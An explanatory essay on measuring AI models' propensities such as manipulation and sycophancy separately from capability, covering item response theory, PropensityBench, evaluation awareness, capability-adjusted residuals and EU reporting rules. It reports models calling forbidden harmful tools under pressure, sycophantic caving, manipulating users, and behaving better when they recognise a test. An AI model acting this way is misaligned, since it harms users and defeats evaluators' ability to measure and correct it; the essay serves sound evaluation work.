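The simplest way to keep ability from affecting the results is to ask questions that all the models can answer. Suppose two models each abandon 20% of their correct answers under pushback. On a hard test, where the older model answers 60% of questions correctly and the newer one 90%, their raw rates, measured over all questions, are 12% and 18%. On an easy test, where they answer 98% and 100% correctly, the raw rates are 19.6% and 20%, so the gap in knowledge hardly affects the comparison.

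A test item must be easy enough that even a weak model has every skill the behaviour requires. If a user only hints at a preferred answer, a weak model may miss the hint and seem independent, as may have happened in the sycophancy test that Ren and colleagues surveyed in 2024. Stating the user's view outright avoids this.

Easy items can also make cave rates too low to compare, because models rarely abandon easy answers. Evaluators would need about 2,300 questions per model to have an 80% chance of telling a cave rate of 1% from one of 2%.

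### Why a propensity needs two limits

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues turn the idea of easy items into a formal measurement. They start from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a person's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. In its standard form, the probability that a model succeeds on an item is

P = σ(a·(θ − b))

where θ is the model's capability, b is the item's difficulty and a sets how steeply the curve rises. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) climbs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0, so a model whose capability matches the difficulty succeeds half the time. The curve only rises, because more capability never makes success less likely.

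A propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. Suppose a model has to pick the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot held $200, the model could have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. Each item therefore has a band of acceptable propensities, with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and the formula multiplies two logistic functions:

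P = A · σ(a′·(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′·(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, on a scale that the researchers' scoring guides divide into levels from −3 to +3. The first function is small when θ is below the lower limit, and the second is small when θ is above the upper one. The other two symbols depend on r, which is half the width of the band:

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′·r)²

The adjusted slope a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the success rate close to 50% at both limits. The factor A raises the peak to exactly 1. If either limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes an ordinary one-sided curve, so the capability model is a special case.

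One of the paper's examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. On a scale of risk aversion, the band runs from −3 to +1, which gives r = 2. If a = 1, then a′ = 1.65 and A = 1.08.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|
| −4 (reckless) | 17% |
| −3 (lower limit) | 54% |
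| −1 (middle of the band) | 100% |
| 0 (neutral) | 90% |
| +1 (upper limit) | 54% |
| +2 (very cautious) | 17% |

A model with no bias toward or against risk should always take the highest average payoff. The formula gives it only 90% because the curve peaks in the middle of the band, which here is slightly risk-seeking.

The researchers estimate a model's propensity as the value of θ that makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable. A model that succeeds on items with bands from −1 to +3 and from −3 to +2, but fails on one with a band from −3 to 0, probably has a propensity between 0 and 2.

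The formula has no term for capability, so if a model chose the wrong gamble because it couldn't work out the average payoffs, that error would count as evidence of its attitude to risk. The method therefore depends on items that every model can solve.

### Testing the model on four propensities

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 350 easy multiple-choice items for each of four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which is the tendency to give opinions on subjects one doesn't know about. In one item, the model has to choose the most fuel-efficient car from a red one at 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one at 14.9 and a yellow one at 21.2. Another language model, GPT-4.1, set the band for each item.

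The researchers then instructed twelve models to adopt each level of each propensity, from −3 to +3, and checked whether the estimates changed accordingly. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the instructed and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or higher. The method can therefore detect a change in behaviour when the items and the model stay the same. But following these instructions is itself a capability. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 still scored as prudent when told to speak beyond its knowledge, and the researchers could not tell whether it was resisting the instruction or was unable to follow it.

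The estimates without any instruction are the most relevant for comparing model generations, but some of them are weak. For risk aversion, the fitted curve predicted the answers of ten of the twelve models little or no better than a constant success rate would have. This is partly expected because a nearly neutral model succeeds on almost every item, which leaves little variation to explain. However, GPT-4o and o1 both had clearly risk-seeking estimates of −1.34, and their curves also fit no better than a constant rate.

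The researchers also tested whether information about propensity helps predict success on other questions. They took 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer, and trained a program to predict which each model would get right. When the program used only the capabilities each question demands, its average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Adding each question's demands on ultracrepidarianism raised it by 0.016 to 0.019.

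On six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity, the gain was 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen in training. Predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. When the training data included questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant.

Propensity thus adds some information that capability lacks, but the gains are small. The paper also claims that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others, but the evidence for this is indirect, because the program's inputs describe what each question demands and do not include the value of θ that the researchers estimated for the model from the easy items.

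### What the 2026 battery adds

Manipulation was not among the four propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides scoring guides and 8,376 test items for 28 propensities. These include agreeableness, conformity and Machiavellianism, a personality trait associated with manipulating others for personal gain. The battery has no separate scale for manipulation or sycophancy, and the paper doesn't estimate any model's propensities.

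The paper instead checks whether two language models agree about the items. GPT-4o wrote each item with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 judged the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of items, and both their limits were within one level on 83.2%. Agreement was lowest on the items meant to separate a neutral model from a mildly biased one, with exact matches on only 8% to 9%. These items would matter most for comparing two well-behaved generations.

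Sycophancy would fit the two-sided model well, because a language model can fail by yielding too readily when the user is wrong or too rarely when the user is right. Signal detection separates the same two errors. Manipulation fits less naturally, because it is hard to think of a task that a language model could fail by manipulating too little. With no lower limit, the formula reduces to a single falling curve. An evaluator could still use that curve to grade items by the strength of the temptation, from a small sales bonus to the threat of shutdown, and to estimate how much temptation a language model resists.

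### Supplying the capability

Some behaviour, such as designing a pathogen, requires skills that many models lack and can't be made into an easy test item. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving each model simulated tools that appear to do the difficult part, so the model only has to decide whether to use them.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (attempts by an AI system to copy itself or gain resources). Each scenario runs once under each of six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, financial losses or threats to replace the model, making 5,874 tests.

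1. The model receives a task and two tools that can supposedly complete it. The instructions forbid one of them and describe the harm it would cause.
2. The model gathers the information that the permitted tool requires and calls it. The call always returns an error, along with a statement that the model did nothing wrong.
3. If the model gives up or uses its 12 turns, it receives a message that increases the pressure. There are up to 12 such messages, from increasingly senior people.
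4. The test ends when the model calls the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model calls the forbidden tool at any point, averaged over the four domains. Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models. They also repeated the tests with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool, without changing its function or the warning. The table below shows results for seven of the models.

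| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

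The two Gemini Flash models show that a comparison between generations can depend on the test situation. The newer model used the forbidden tool about ten times as often as the older one without pressure, but less often than the older one under pressure. A developer could report either result as the change in propensity.

The score also rises with the number of chances a model has to call the forbidden tool. A model with a 2% chance of calling it at each of the 13 stages (the initial task and the 12 messages) would call it at least once in 23% of scenarios. Because the permitted tool never works, the score measures whether a model breaks a rule rather than leave a task unfinished. It is weaker evidence of what the model does when the permitted tool works.

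None of the scenarios is designed to measure manipulation, but evaluators could adapt the method. For example, they could ask a model to keep a customer from cancelling a subscription and give it two prewritten messages, one with accurate information about the service and the other with a false deadline. They could tell the model that both messages work equally well, then that the honest one failed to send. Because the messages are already written, the model's writing skill would not affect its ability to manipulate the customer. However, the test would cover only the kinds of manipulation that the evaluators thought to write down, and a model that rejects an obviously false deadline might still mislead the customer more subtly in its own words.

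### Is LMArena Elo a good measure of capability?

Sehwag and colleagues compared their scores with Elo ratings, which LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) calculates from its users' votes. They report a correlation of about 0.10 and conclude that general capability is largely decoupled from propensity. It is unclear whether models with higher Elo ratings used the forbidden tool slightly more or slightly less, because the caption of the plot describes the correlation as between Elo and use of the tool, but the text describes it as between Elo and safety.

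In either case, twelve models are too few to support the conclusion. The measured correlation is 0.10, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be about -0.5 or 0.5.

Elo is also a doubtful measure of capability here, because it reflects what voters like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer, so a model could gain rating points by flattering people. Votes on short chats are also weak evidence of whether a model can use tools over a long task. A capability score built from many benchmarks, like the one used to calculate the capabilities correlation, would allow a better test of the claim.

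Comparisons within model families suggest that any relation between capability and use of the forbidden tool is inconsistent. Llama 3.1 70B used the tool less often than the 8B version (55.4% against 66.5%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro used it more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. These comparisons don't rely on Elo ratings, though there are only two of them.

### Where ability still matters

Models given the same tools can still differ in how well they use them. The permitted tool in PropensityBench needs information that the model must first collect, while the forbidden one needs no inputs. A model that struggles to collect the information may turn to the forbidden tool because it is easier to call. One that loses track of a long conversation may forget the warning against using that tool. Either weakness would raise the model's score even if the model were no more willing to cause harm.

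Models may also differ in how well they predict the consequences of their choices. When Sehwag and colleagues asked directly whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases, so ignorance of the rule can't explain the results. But a model can correctly identify a rule without being able to predict what would happen if it broke it. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name had a large effect, which suggests that some models responded more to the name than to the description of the harm. Evaluators could check this by asking each model, in a separate conversation, what would follow from each choice. They could then compare two model generations only on scenarios where both describe the consequences correctly.

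Results from easy, stylised items may also not hold in realistic work. A model that never chooses a manipulative message from a list might write one after several hours of failed negotiation. Conversely, a model can manipulate more on stylised items than in realistic work, as some did in the customer-service test by Basta and colleagues. Harder, more realistic tasks would give better evidence about actual use, but they bring back the differences in ability that easy items remove.

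### When stronger models recognise the test

Another problem with easy items is that they look like tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work on features that reveal an evaluation, including specialised terminology, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges. Multiple-choice questions about gambles and coloured cars would be easy to recognise as tests, and so would a scenario in which a tool fails every time while the boss sends increasingly desperate emails.

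Larger models are generally better at noticing that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability grows with model size according to a power law. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that it also varies with the model family and the type of training. A newer model could therefore recognise more tests than a predecessor of the same size.

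Recognition lowers a measured propensity if models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Let t be the share of scenarios that a model recognises as tests, p₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those, and p₀ its rate in scenarios it takes to be real. The measured rate is

t·p₁ + (1 − t)·p₀

Suppose two models misbehave in 5% of the scenarios they recognise as tests and 30% of those they don't. If the older model recognises 20% of scenarios and the newer one 70%, their measured rates are 25% and 12.5%. The newer model seems half as prone to misbehave, but both would misbehave at the same 30% rate in real use if they took it to be real.

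There is less evidence on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour than on whether models can recognise one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats recognition as a capability. It deliberately leaves out the propensity to act on that recognition and calls measuring this propensity a nascent problem. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were not reliable.

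Discarding the transcripts in which a model says it is being tested removes only part of the effect. According to *EvalDetectBench*, models without a reasoning stage mention the test less than 1% of the time, and any model may recognise a test without saying so. Suppose each model in the example runs 100 scenarios. The older model mentions the test in 10 of the 20 it recognises, and the newer one in 30 of its 70. After evaluators discard those transcripts, the measured rates are about 27% and 16%. The gap is a little smaller, but it still comes entirely from recognition.

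Asking models directly whether they recognize a test also has limits. *EvalDetectBench* found that the prompts that best reveal this recognition differ between model families, so a fixed set of prompts can make some models seem less aware than they are. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for recognition there. In all six models tested in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a simple classifier could use activations to tell test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

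Researchers can also alter that internal signal, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports, and then repeat the test. If bad behaviour rises when the signal is weaker, the original score probably understated the propensity. The change might also affect other behaviour, so evaluators would need to confirm that the model answers easy factual questions as before. Outside evaluators usually can't alter the signal in a commercial model because they have no access to its activations.

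## Adjusting scores for capability and choosing what to report

Outside evaluators may have only two published numbers for each model, a manipulation score and a capability score. Without the model's activations or transcripts, which they often lack, they have to separate tendency from ability statistically. Suppose a developer's older model has a capability score of 120 and manipulates in 30% of test cases, while its successor has a capability score of 140 and manipulates in 34%. Some or all of the 4-percentage-point rise in manipulation may come from the 20-point gain in capability.

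### Matching and ratios

One option is to compare only models of similar capability. Evaluators can't match these two models with each other, but the new generation may include a smaller model about as capable as the old one. If the smaller model has a capability score of 121 and manipulates in 24% of cases, the new generation manipulates less than the old one at roughly the same capability. This is weak evidence about the larger successor if the developer trained the two new models differently. Matching on overall capability can also miss differences in narrower skills.

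Another option is to divide the manipulation score by the capability score. The older model gets 30/120 = 0.250 and the successor 34/140 = 0.243, a slight improvement. Dividing assumes that manipulation is proportional to capability and that zero on the capability scale means no capability, but many indices have an arbitrary zero. Subtracting 100 from every capability score would change nothing about the models, yet the ratios would become 30/20 = 1.5 and 34/40 = 0.85, a fall of 43%.

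Ratios can also create correlations. In the next example, the sycophancy and deception scores of four models have zero correlation with each other and with capability.

| Model | Capability | Sycophancy | Deception | Sycophancy / capability | Deception / capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
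| D | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two ratios correlate at 0.54 because C and D have larger denominators in both columns. An evaluator who looked only at the ratios might conclude that sycophancy and deception share a cause.

### Residuals from a trend line

The usual capability-adjusted score is a residual, which is the difference between a model's actual score and the score its capability predicts.

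1. Choose a capability index and a set of earlier models before testing the new one.
2. Fit a line that predicts the earlier models' manipulation scores from their capability.
3. Use the line to predict the new model's score.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score.

If a is the line's intercept and b its slope,

residual = actual score − (a + b × capability)

Suppose seven earlier models, including the older one in the example, fit the line

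manipulation score = 25 + 0.5 × (capability − 110)

| | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 120 | 140 |
| Actual score | 30 | 34 |
| Predicted score | 30 | 40 |
| Residual | 0 | −6 |

The successor's raw score is 4 points worse than its predecessor's, but its adjusted score is 6 points better. The successor manipulates more than its predecessor but less than the trend predicts for a model of its capability.

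Evaluators should leave the new model out of the fit, because including it would pull the line toward its score. In this example, its residual would shrink from −6 to −3.2.

### Allowing for differences between developers

The seven earlier models come from three developers.

| Developer | Capability of each model | Manipulation score of each model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 100, 110 | 16, 18, 20 |
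| B | 110, 120, 130 | 30, 32, 34 |
| C (the older model) | 120 | 30 |

Within A and within B, 10 more points of capability add only 2 points of manipulation, a slope of 0.2. The line through all seven models is steeper because B's models are more capable on average and also, at equal capability, 10 points more manipulative than A's. A model with developer effects separates these two differences by giving each developer its own baseline:

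manipulation score = developer's baseline + b × capability

With b = 0.2 and C's baseline taken from its older model, the successor's predicted score is 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 34. This equals its actual score, so the 6-point improvement disappears.

If B's higher scores come from something like the ratings it trains on, 0.2 is the better estimate of the effect of capability. But each developer's slope here depends on three models, and C's baseline depends on one. The slopes may also differ between developers, as the correlations within single companies did in the audit by Wang and colleagues. A developer's baseline also includes whatever that developer has always done, so if C has flattered users for years, that habit doesn't appear in the residual. This method is therefore better for detecting changes in one developer than for comparing developers.

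### Effective robustness in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers have used residuals for a similar problem. A classifier trained on one collection of photographs usually does worse on a new collection, and some training techniques are meant to reduce this drop. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new photographs only because it started out much more accurate.

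Taori and colleagues tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on new photographs from its accuracy on the original ones, with both expressed as log odds instead of percentages. They fitted it only to the 78 models trained without any special technique for robustness. They defined a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy the line predicted. On a re-collected version of the ImageNet test, accuracy on the original photographs predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. Most techniques for improving robustness did not raise accuracy above the line when the photographs changed in natural ways like this.

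A model can have a good residual and still get a poor result. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images were on average 6.7 points more accurate than predicted on a test with neighbouring video frames. But for one common type of model, this training lowered accuracy on the test by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in actual accuracy after the training. The successor in the manipulation example also has a better residual but a worse raw score.

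A straight line also failed to fit the results on one set of photographs, which its creators had chosen because a particular classifier got them wrong. Models weaker than that classifier scored near chance, but scores rose steeply among stronger models. Evaluators who build a manipulation test from prompts on which one earlier model misbehaved may see a similar bend at that model's level of capability.

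Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found a more serious problem. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned images from the web. The models trained on captioned images seemed more robust when the predictions were based on ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the predictions were based on accuracy on a test made from captioned images. Each group scored lower on the test that didn't match its training data, so predictions from that test were too low for that group and made it look more robust.

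Shi and colleagues addressed this by predicting from both tests at once. The average advantage of models trained on LAION, a large set of captioned images, then fell from 5.96 points to about zero. On a test made of sketches, the predictions explained 94% of the variation, up from 28%. However, evaluators need to know what data each model trained on to use this method, and companies often keep that private.

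Capability indices for language models can mislead in the same way. Suppose the successor scores 140 on an index of academic knowledge but only 124 on an index of conversational skill, and the older model scores 120 on both. If the same line fits both indices, the successor's predicted manipulation score is 32 on the conversational index, so its residual is +2 instead of −6. A developer could also improve a model's residual by training it on the capability tests. With a slope of 0.5, inflating the capability score by 10 points lowers the residual by 5.

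### What a noisy capability index leaves behind

Even an index of the right ability can measure it imprecisely. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulated summer, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected the real temperature.

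Noise in a capability index flattens the fitted line. If the index has a reliability of 0.7, a true slope of 0.5 tends to appear as 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The line then predicts 28.5 for the older model and 35.5 for the successor, so their residuals are +1.5 and −1.5. The adjusted improvement is 3 points instead of 6, because the adjustment leaves part of capability's effect in the scores. The error makes the stronger model look worse than it should here, but it would make that model look better than it should if manipulation scores fell with capability.

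A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the usual 5% threshold would find an effect when the control variable, if measured perfectly, would account for the whole association.

| Observations | Correlations with the control variable | False findings, reliability 0.4 | False findings, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
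| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Larger samples produce more false findings because they make the leftover confounding easier to detect. Comparisons across models usually have a few dozen data points, which puts them near the first row. An evaluator who enters thousands of conversations as separate observations could be much closer to the last row.

Combining several benchmarks makes a capability index more reliable. By a standard formula, six equally good measures with a reliability of 0.4 each have a combined reliability of 0.8. Evaluators who know an index's reliability can also correct the slope, here by dividing 0.35 by 0.7. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build measurement error into the analysis. None of these methods corrects an index that measures the wrong ability. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling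 for covariates in observational research* warns that authors often write "We controlled for..." when they did not, and claims to have controlled for capability deserve the same suspicion.

### Predicting beyond the earlier models

A new flagship is often more capable than every model used to fit the line. In the example, the earlier models have capability scores from 90 to 130, and the successor scores 140. The seven points scatter around the line, so the predicted score of 40 has a 95% interval of about 28 to 52. The actual score of 34 is well inside that interval, so the residual of −6 is compatible with a model that follows the trend.

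That interval also assumes that the trend stays straight. The line can't hold everywhere, because it predicts less than 0% for any model with a capability score below 60. A curve based on log odds always predicts between 0% and 100%. If it has the same height and slope as the line at a capability of 110, it stays within 1.5 points of the line across the earlier models but predicts about 43% at 140. The successor's residual would then be about −9. It would be hard to tell from the earlier models which shape is right, and the trend might also bend downward, as it may for sycophancy.

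### When capability itself causes the manipulation

A stronger model may manipulate more because it is stronger. For instance, it may recognise what a lonely user wants to hear, and so find more chances to exploit that. Adjusting for capability, as the example has done so far, then leaves part of the harm out of the score. Suppose every developer's models move along the line from a capability of 90 to 130. Manipulation rises from 15% to 35% of cases, but every residual remains zero.

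Task completion raised a similar issue in the persuasion experiments, where adjusting for it did not reduce the larger models' actual effect on readers. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, written for brain studies, makes the general point that whether a variable is a confound depends on the question, not the data. Capability is a confound if the question is whether new training data made a model more willing to manipulate. If the question is how much manipulation users will encounter, capability is one of the causes, and its effect should stay in the estimate.

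The same paper warns that adjusting for many variables may remove the signal completely. With seven models, an evaluator who added release date, model size, reasoning effort and a few other controls could fit all seven scores exactly, leaving every residual at zero whatever the models' tendencies were.

### Setting a capability goal first

Developers who can train several versions of a model have an alternative to statistical adjustment. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) propose selecting training settings by accuracy on a task with checkable answers before comparing safety. They criticise earlier studies for picking these settings arbitrarily, which makes it hard to know whether a safety method works or has just prevented the model from learning.

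They fine-tuned four small open models and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. One comparison involved SafeLoRA, which is meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on school mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy on the task | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, most accurate version | 68.5% | 6.9% |
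| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |

The version with the fewest harmful replies had gained less than 4 points of accuracy. The most accurate SafeLoRA version provides a fairer test because it was nearly as accurate as the ordinary version, and it gave fewer than half as many harmful replies. A developer trying to reduce manipulation could likewise require each version to reach the same accuracy before comparing them.

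Accuracy on one task doesn't guarantee that a model can still hold a conversation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes gave single-letter replies to safety prompts, and an automated judge marked many of these as unsafe. After Qwen-3-4B was trained on science questions, the rate of replies judged harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, although some of the increase probably came from the judge misclassifying incoherent text. They recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another language model, because high values can reveal incoherent replies.

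The results also depended on the safety test. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on one set of prompts and more on another. The study covers models with up to 8 billion parameters and measures harmful replies, so it is better evidence for the procedure than for any particular prediction about manipulation.

Incoherent replies can also make a weak model look safe. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to trick 37 models into harmful replies and counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Among the 27 models built for particular countries or languages, those with fewer harmful replies tended to have more irrelevant or incoherent ones (a correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since the shares of harmful replies, refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent replies add up to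 100%. It still suggests that several of these models had low rates of harm because they failed to engage with the request. Reports of a manipulation rate should therefore include the share of usable replies.

### Which number answers which question

The appropriate number depends on the decision that someone has to make.

| Question | Number to use |
|---|---|
| How much harm will users face? | The unadjusted rate, with the number of opportunities and the success rate |
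| Did training change the tendency to manipulate? | A conditional or capability-adjusted rate |
| What will the next generation do? | The unadjusted rate, the trend with capability and the model's distance from the trend |

An estimate of expected harm should not adjust for capability, but it does need to weight the raw rate from a benchmark to match the mix of situations in real use. Suppose each model gets a million opportunities to manipulate. The older model makes 300,000 attempts and succeeds in 20% of them, while the successor makes 340,000 and succeeds in 25%. Successful manipulation then rises from 60,000 cases to 85,000, or by 42%.

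Evaluators need to hold ability constant when they make a claim about training. The clearest comparison is between two versions of one base model, one trained with the change being tested and one without it. If those versions aren't available, evaluators can use the cave rate on shared questions or a residual. Unadjusted rates can suggest the wrong direction of effect, as in the earlier example, where greater knowledge raised the raw rate of caving.

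A forecast has to combine the effect of growing capability with the developer's own tendency. Suppose the next model's capability will be 20 points higher, at 160. The trend across developers predicts a manipulation rate of 50% at that capability, so a model that stays 6 points below the trend will manipulate in 44% of cases. If we instead use the slope of 0.2 within developers, the forecast is 34 + 0.2 × 20 = 38%. Both forecasts are higher than the current 34%, even though the first assumes that the developer stays as far below the trend as it is now.

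### Total risk or a separate propensity

The case for reporting total risk is that users encounter the whole model, including its skill. A person whom a chatbot talks out of medical treatment is harmed just as much if the chatbot manipulates less than its capability would predict. If companies reported only residuals, manipulation could grow across the industry without appearing in any company's report. Adjustment also gives developers many ways to make a bad result look better. In the running example, the same two raw scores produced an adjusted change of −6, −3 or zero, depending on the slope, and using an index of conversational skill produced +2.

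The reason to separate tendency from capability is that a raw score can mislead developers about what caused a change. In the example, the developer might abandon a training method that reduced the tendency to manipulate, because the raw score rose anyway. The opposite error is safetywashing, as when a developer attributes a drop in sycophancy to better ratings when it came from the model's greater knowledge. The sycophancy could then return on questions at the edge of that knowledge, where users are least able to spot errors.

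These arguments concern different decisions, so reporting both numbers resolves most of the conflict. The exception is the decision whether to release a model, where the unadjusted rate should take priority because it describes what will happen to people and depends on fewer statistical choices. Evaluators can use an adjusted score to explain a bad unadjusted rate and look for ways to fix it, but they shouldn't use it to excuse that rate. Developers can make claims about training more credible by publishing their index, reference models and method before they test the new model.

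### Capabilities and propensities in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities. The code is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). An appendix to the part for providers of the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" among model capabilities. A separate list of propensities includes the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, with manipulation and deception as examples.

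The distinction matters less when providers decide whether a risk is acceptable. Every provider covered by the chapter must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. For each, the provider must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may also include propensities. A model could therefore move into a higher tier by becoming more persuasive, even if it became less inclined to manipulate, and might stay in the same tier if only its inclination to manipulate increased. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers distortion through persuasion as well as deception.

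Propensity still matters at other stages. Providers have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and the probability depends on how often the model attempts manipulation. A material change in propensities can also be a reason to reassess the provider's whole safety framework. The measure on model evaluations is looser, covering "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances include the tools and access a model has), so its wording would allow a provider to test manipulation only as a capability.

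A comparison between generations fits most naturally in the Model Report, which providers send to the EU's AI Office. The report must describe a model's capabilities and propensities and how they differ from those of the provider's other models on the market. The Code's glossary also mentions controlling for confounding variables as one way to show that an evaluation is sound.

### A reporting template

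A useful report starts with the test conditions: the situations and instructions, the reply length limit, the reasoning setting, the judge and the benchmark version. These should be the same for both generations, or the report should list the differences. The report then gives the results in a table like the one below, which completes the running example with invented figures.

| Result | Older model | Successor |
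|---|---|---|
| Usable replies | 97% | 99% |
| Unadjusted manipulation rate, weighted to real use | 30% | 34% |
| Rate on cases where both models had the opportunity | 32% | 31% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 25% |
| Capability score (earlier models: 90 to 130) | 120 | 140 |
| Residual from the trend across developers | 0 | −6 (±12) |
| Residual with developer effects | 0 | 0 |

Below the table, the report should name the capability index and the reference models, give the sampling error for every rate, and repeat the adjustment with a second index. It should also state separately what the results imply for users and for training. Here, users of the successor would face more attempts at manipulation, and more of those attempts would succeed. The results don't establish that training raised or lowered the model's propensity to manipulate.
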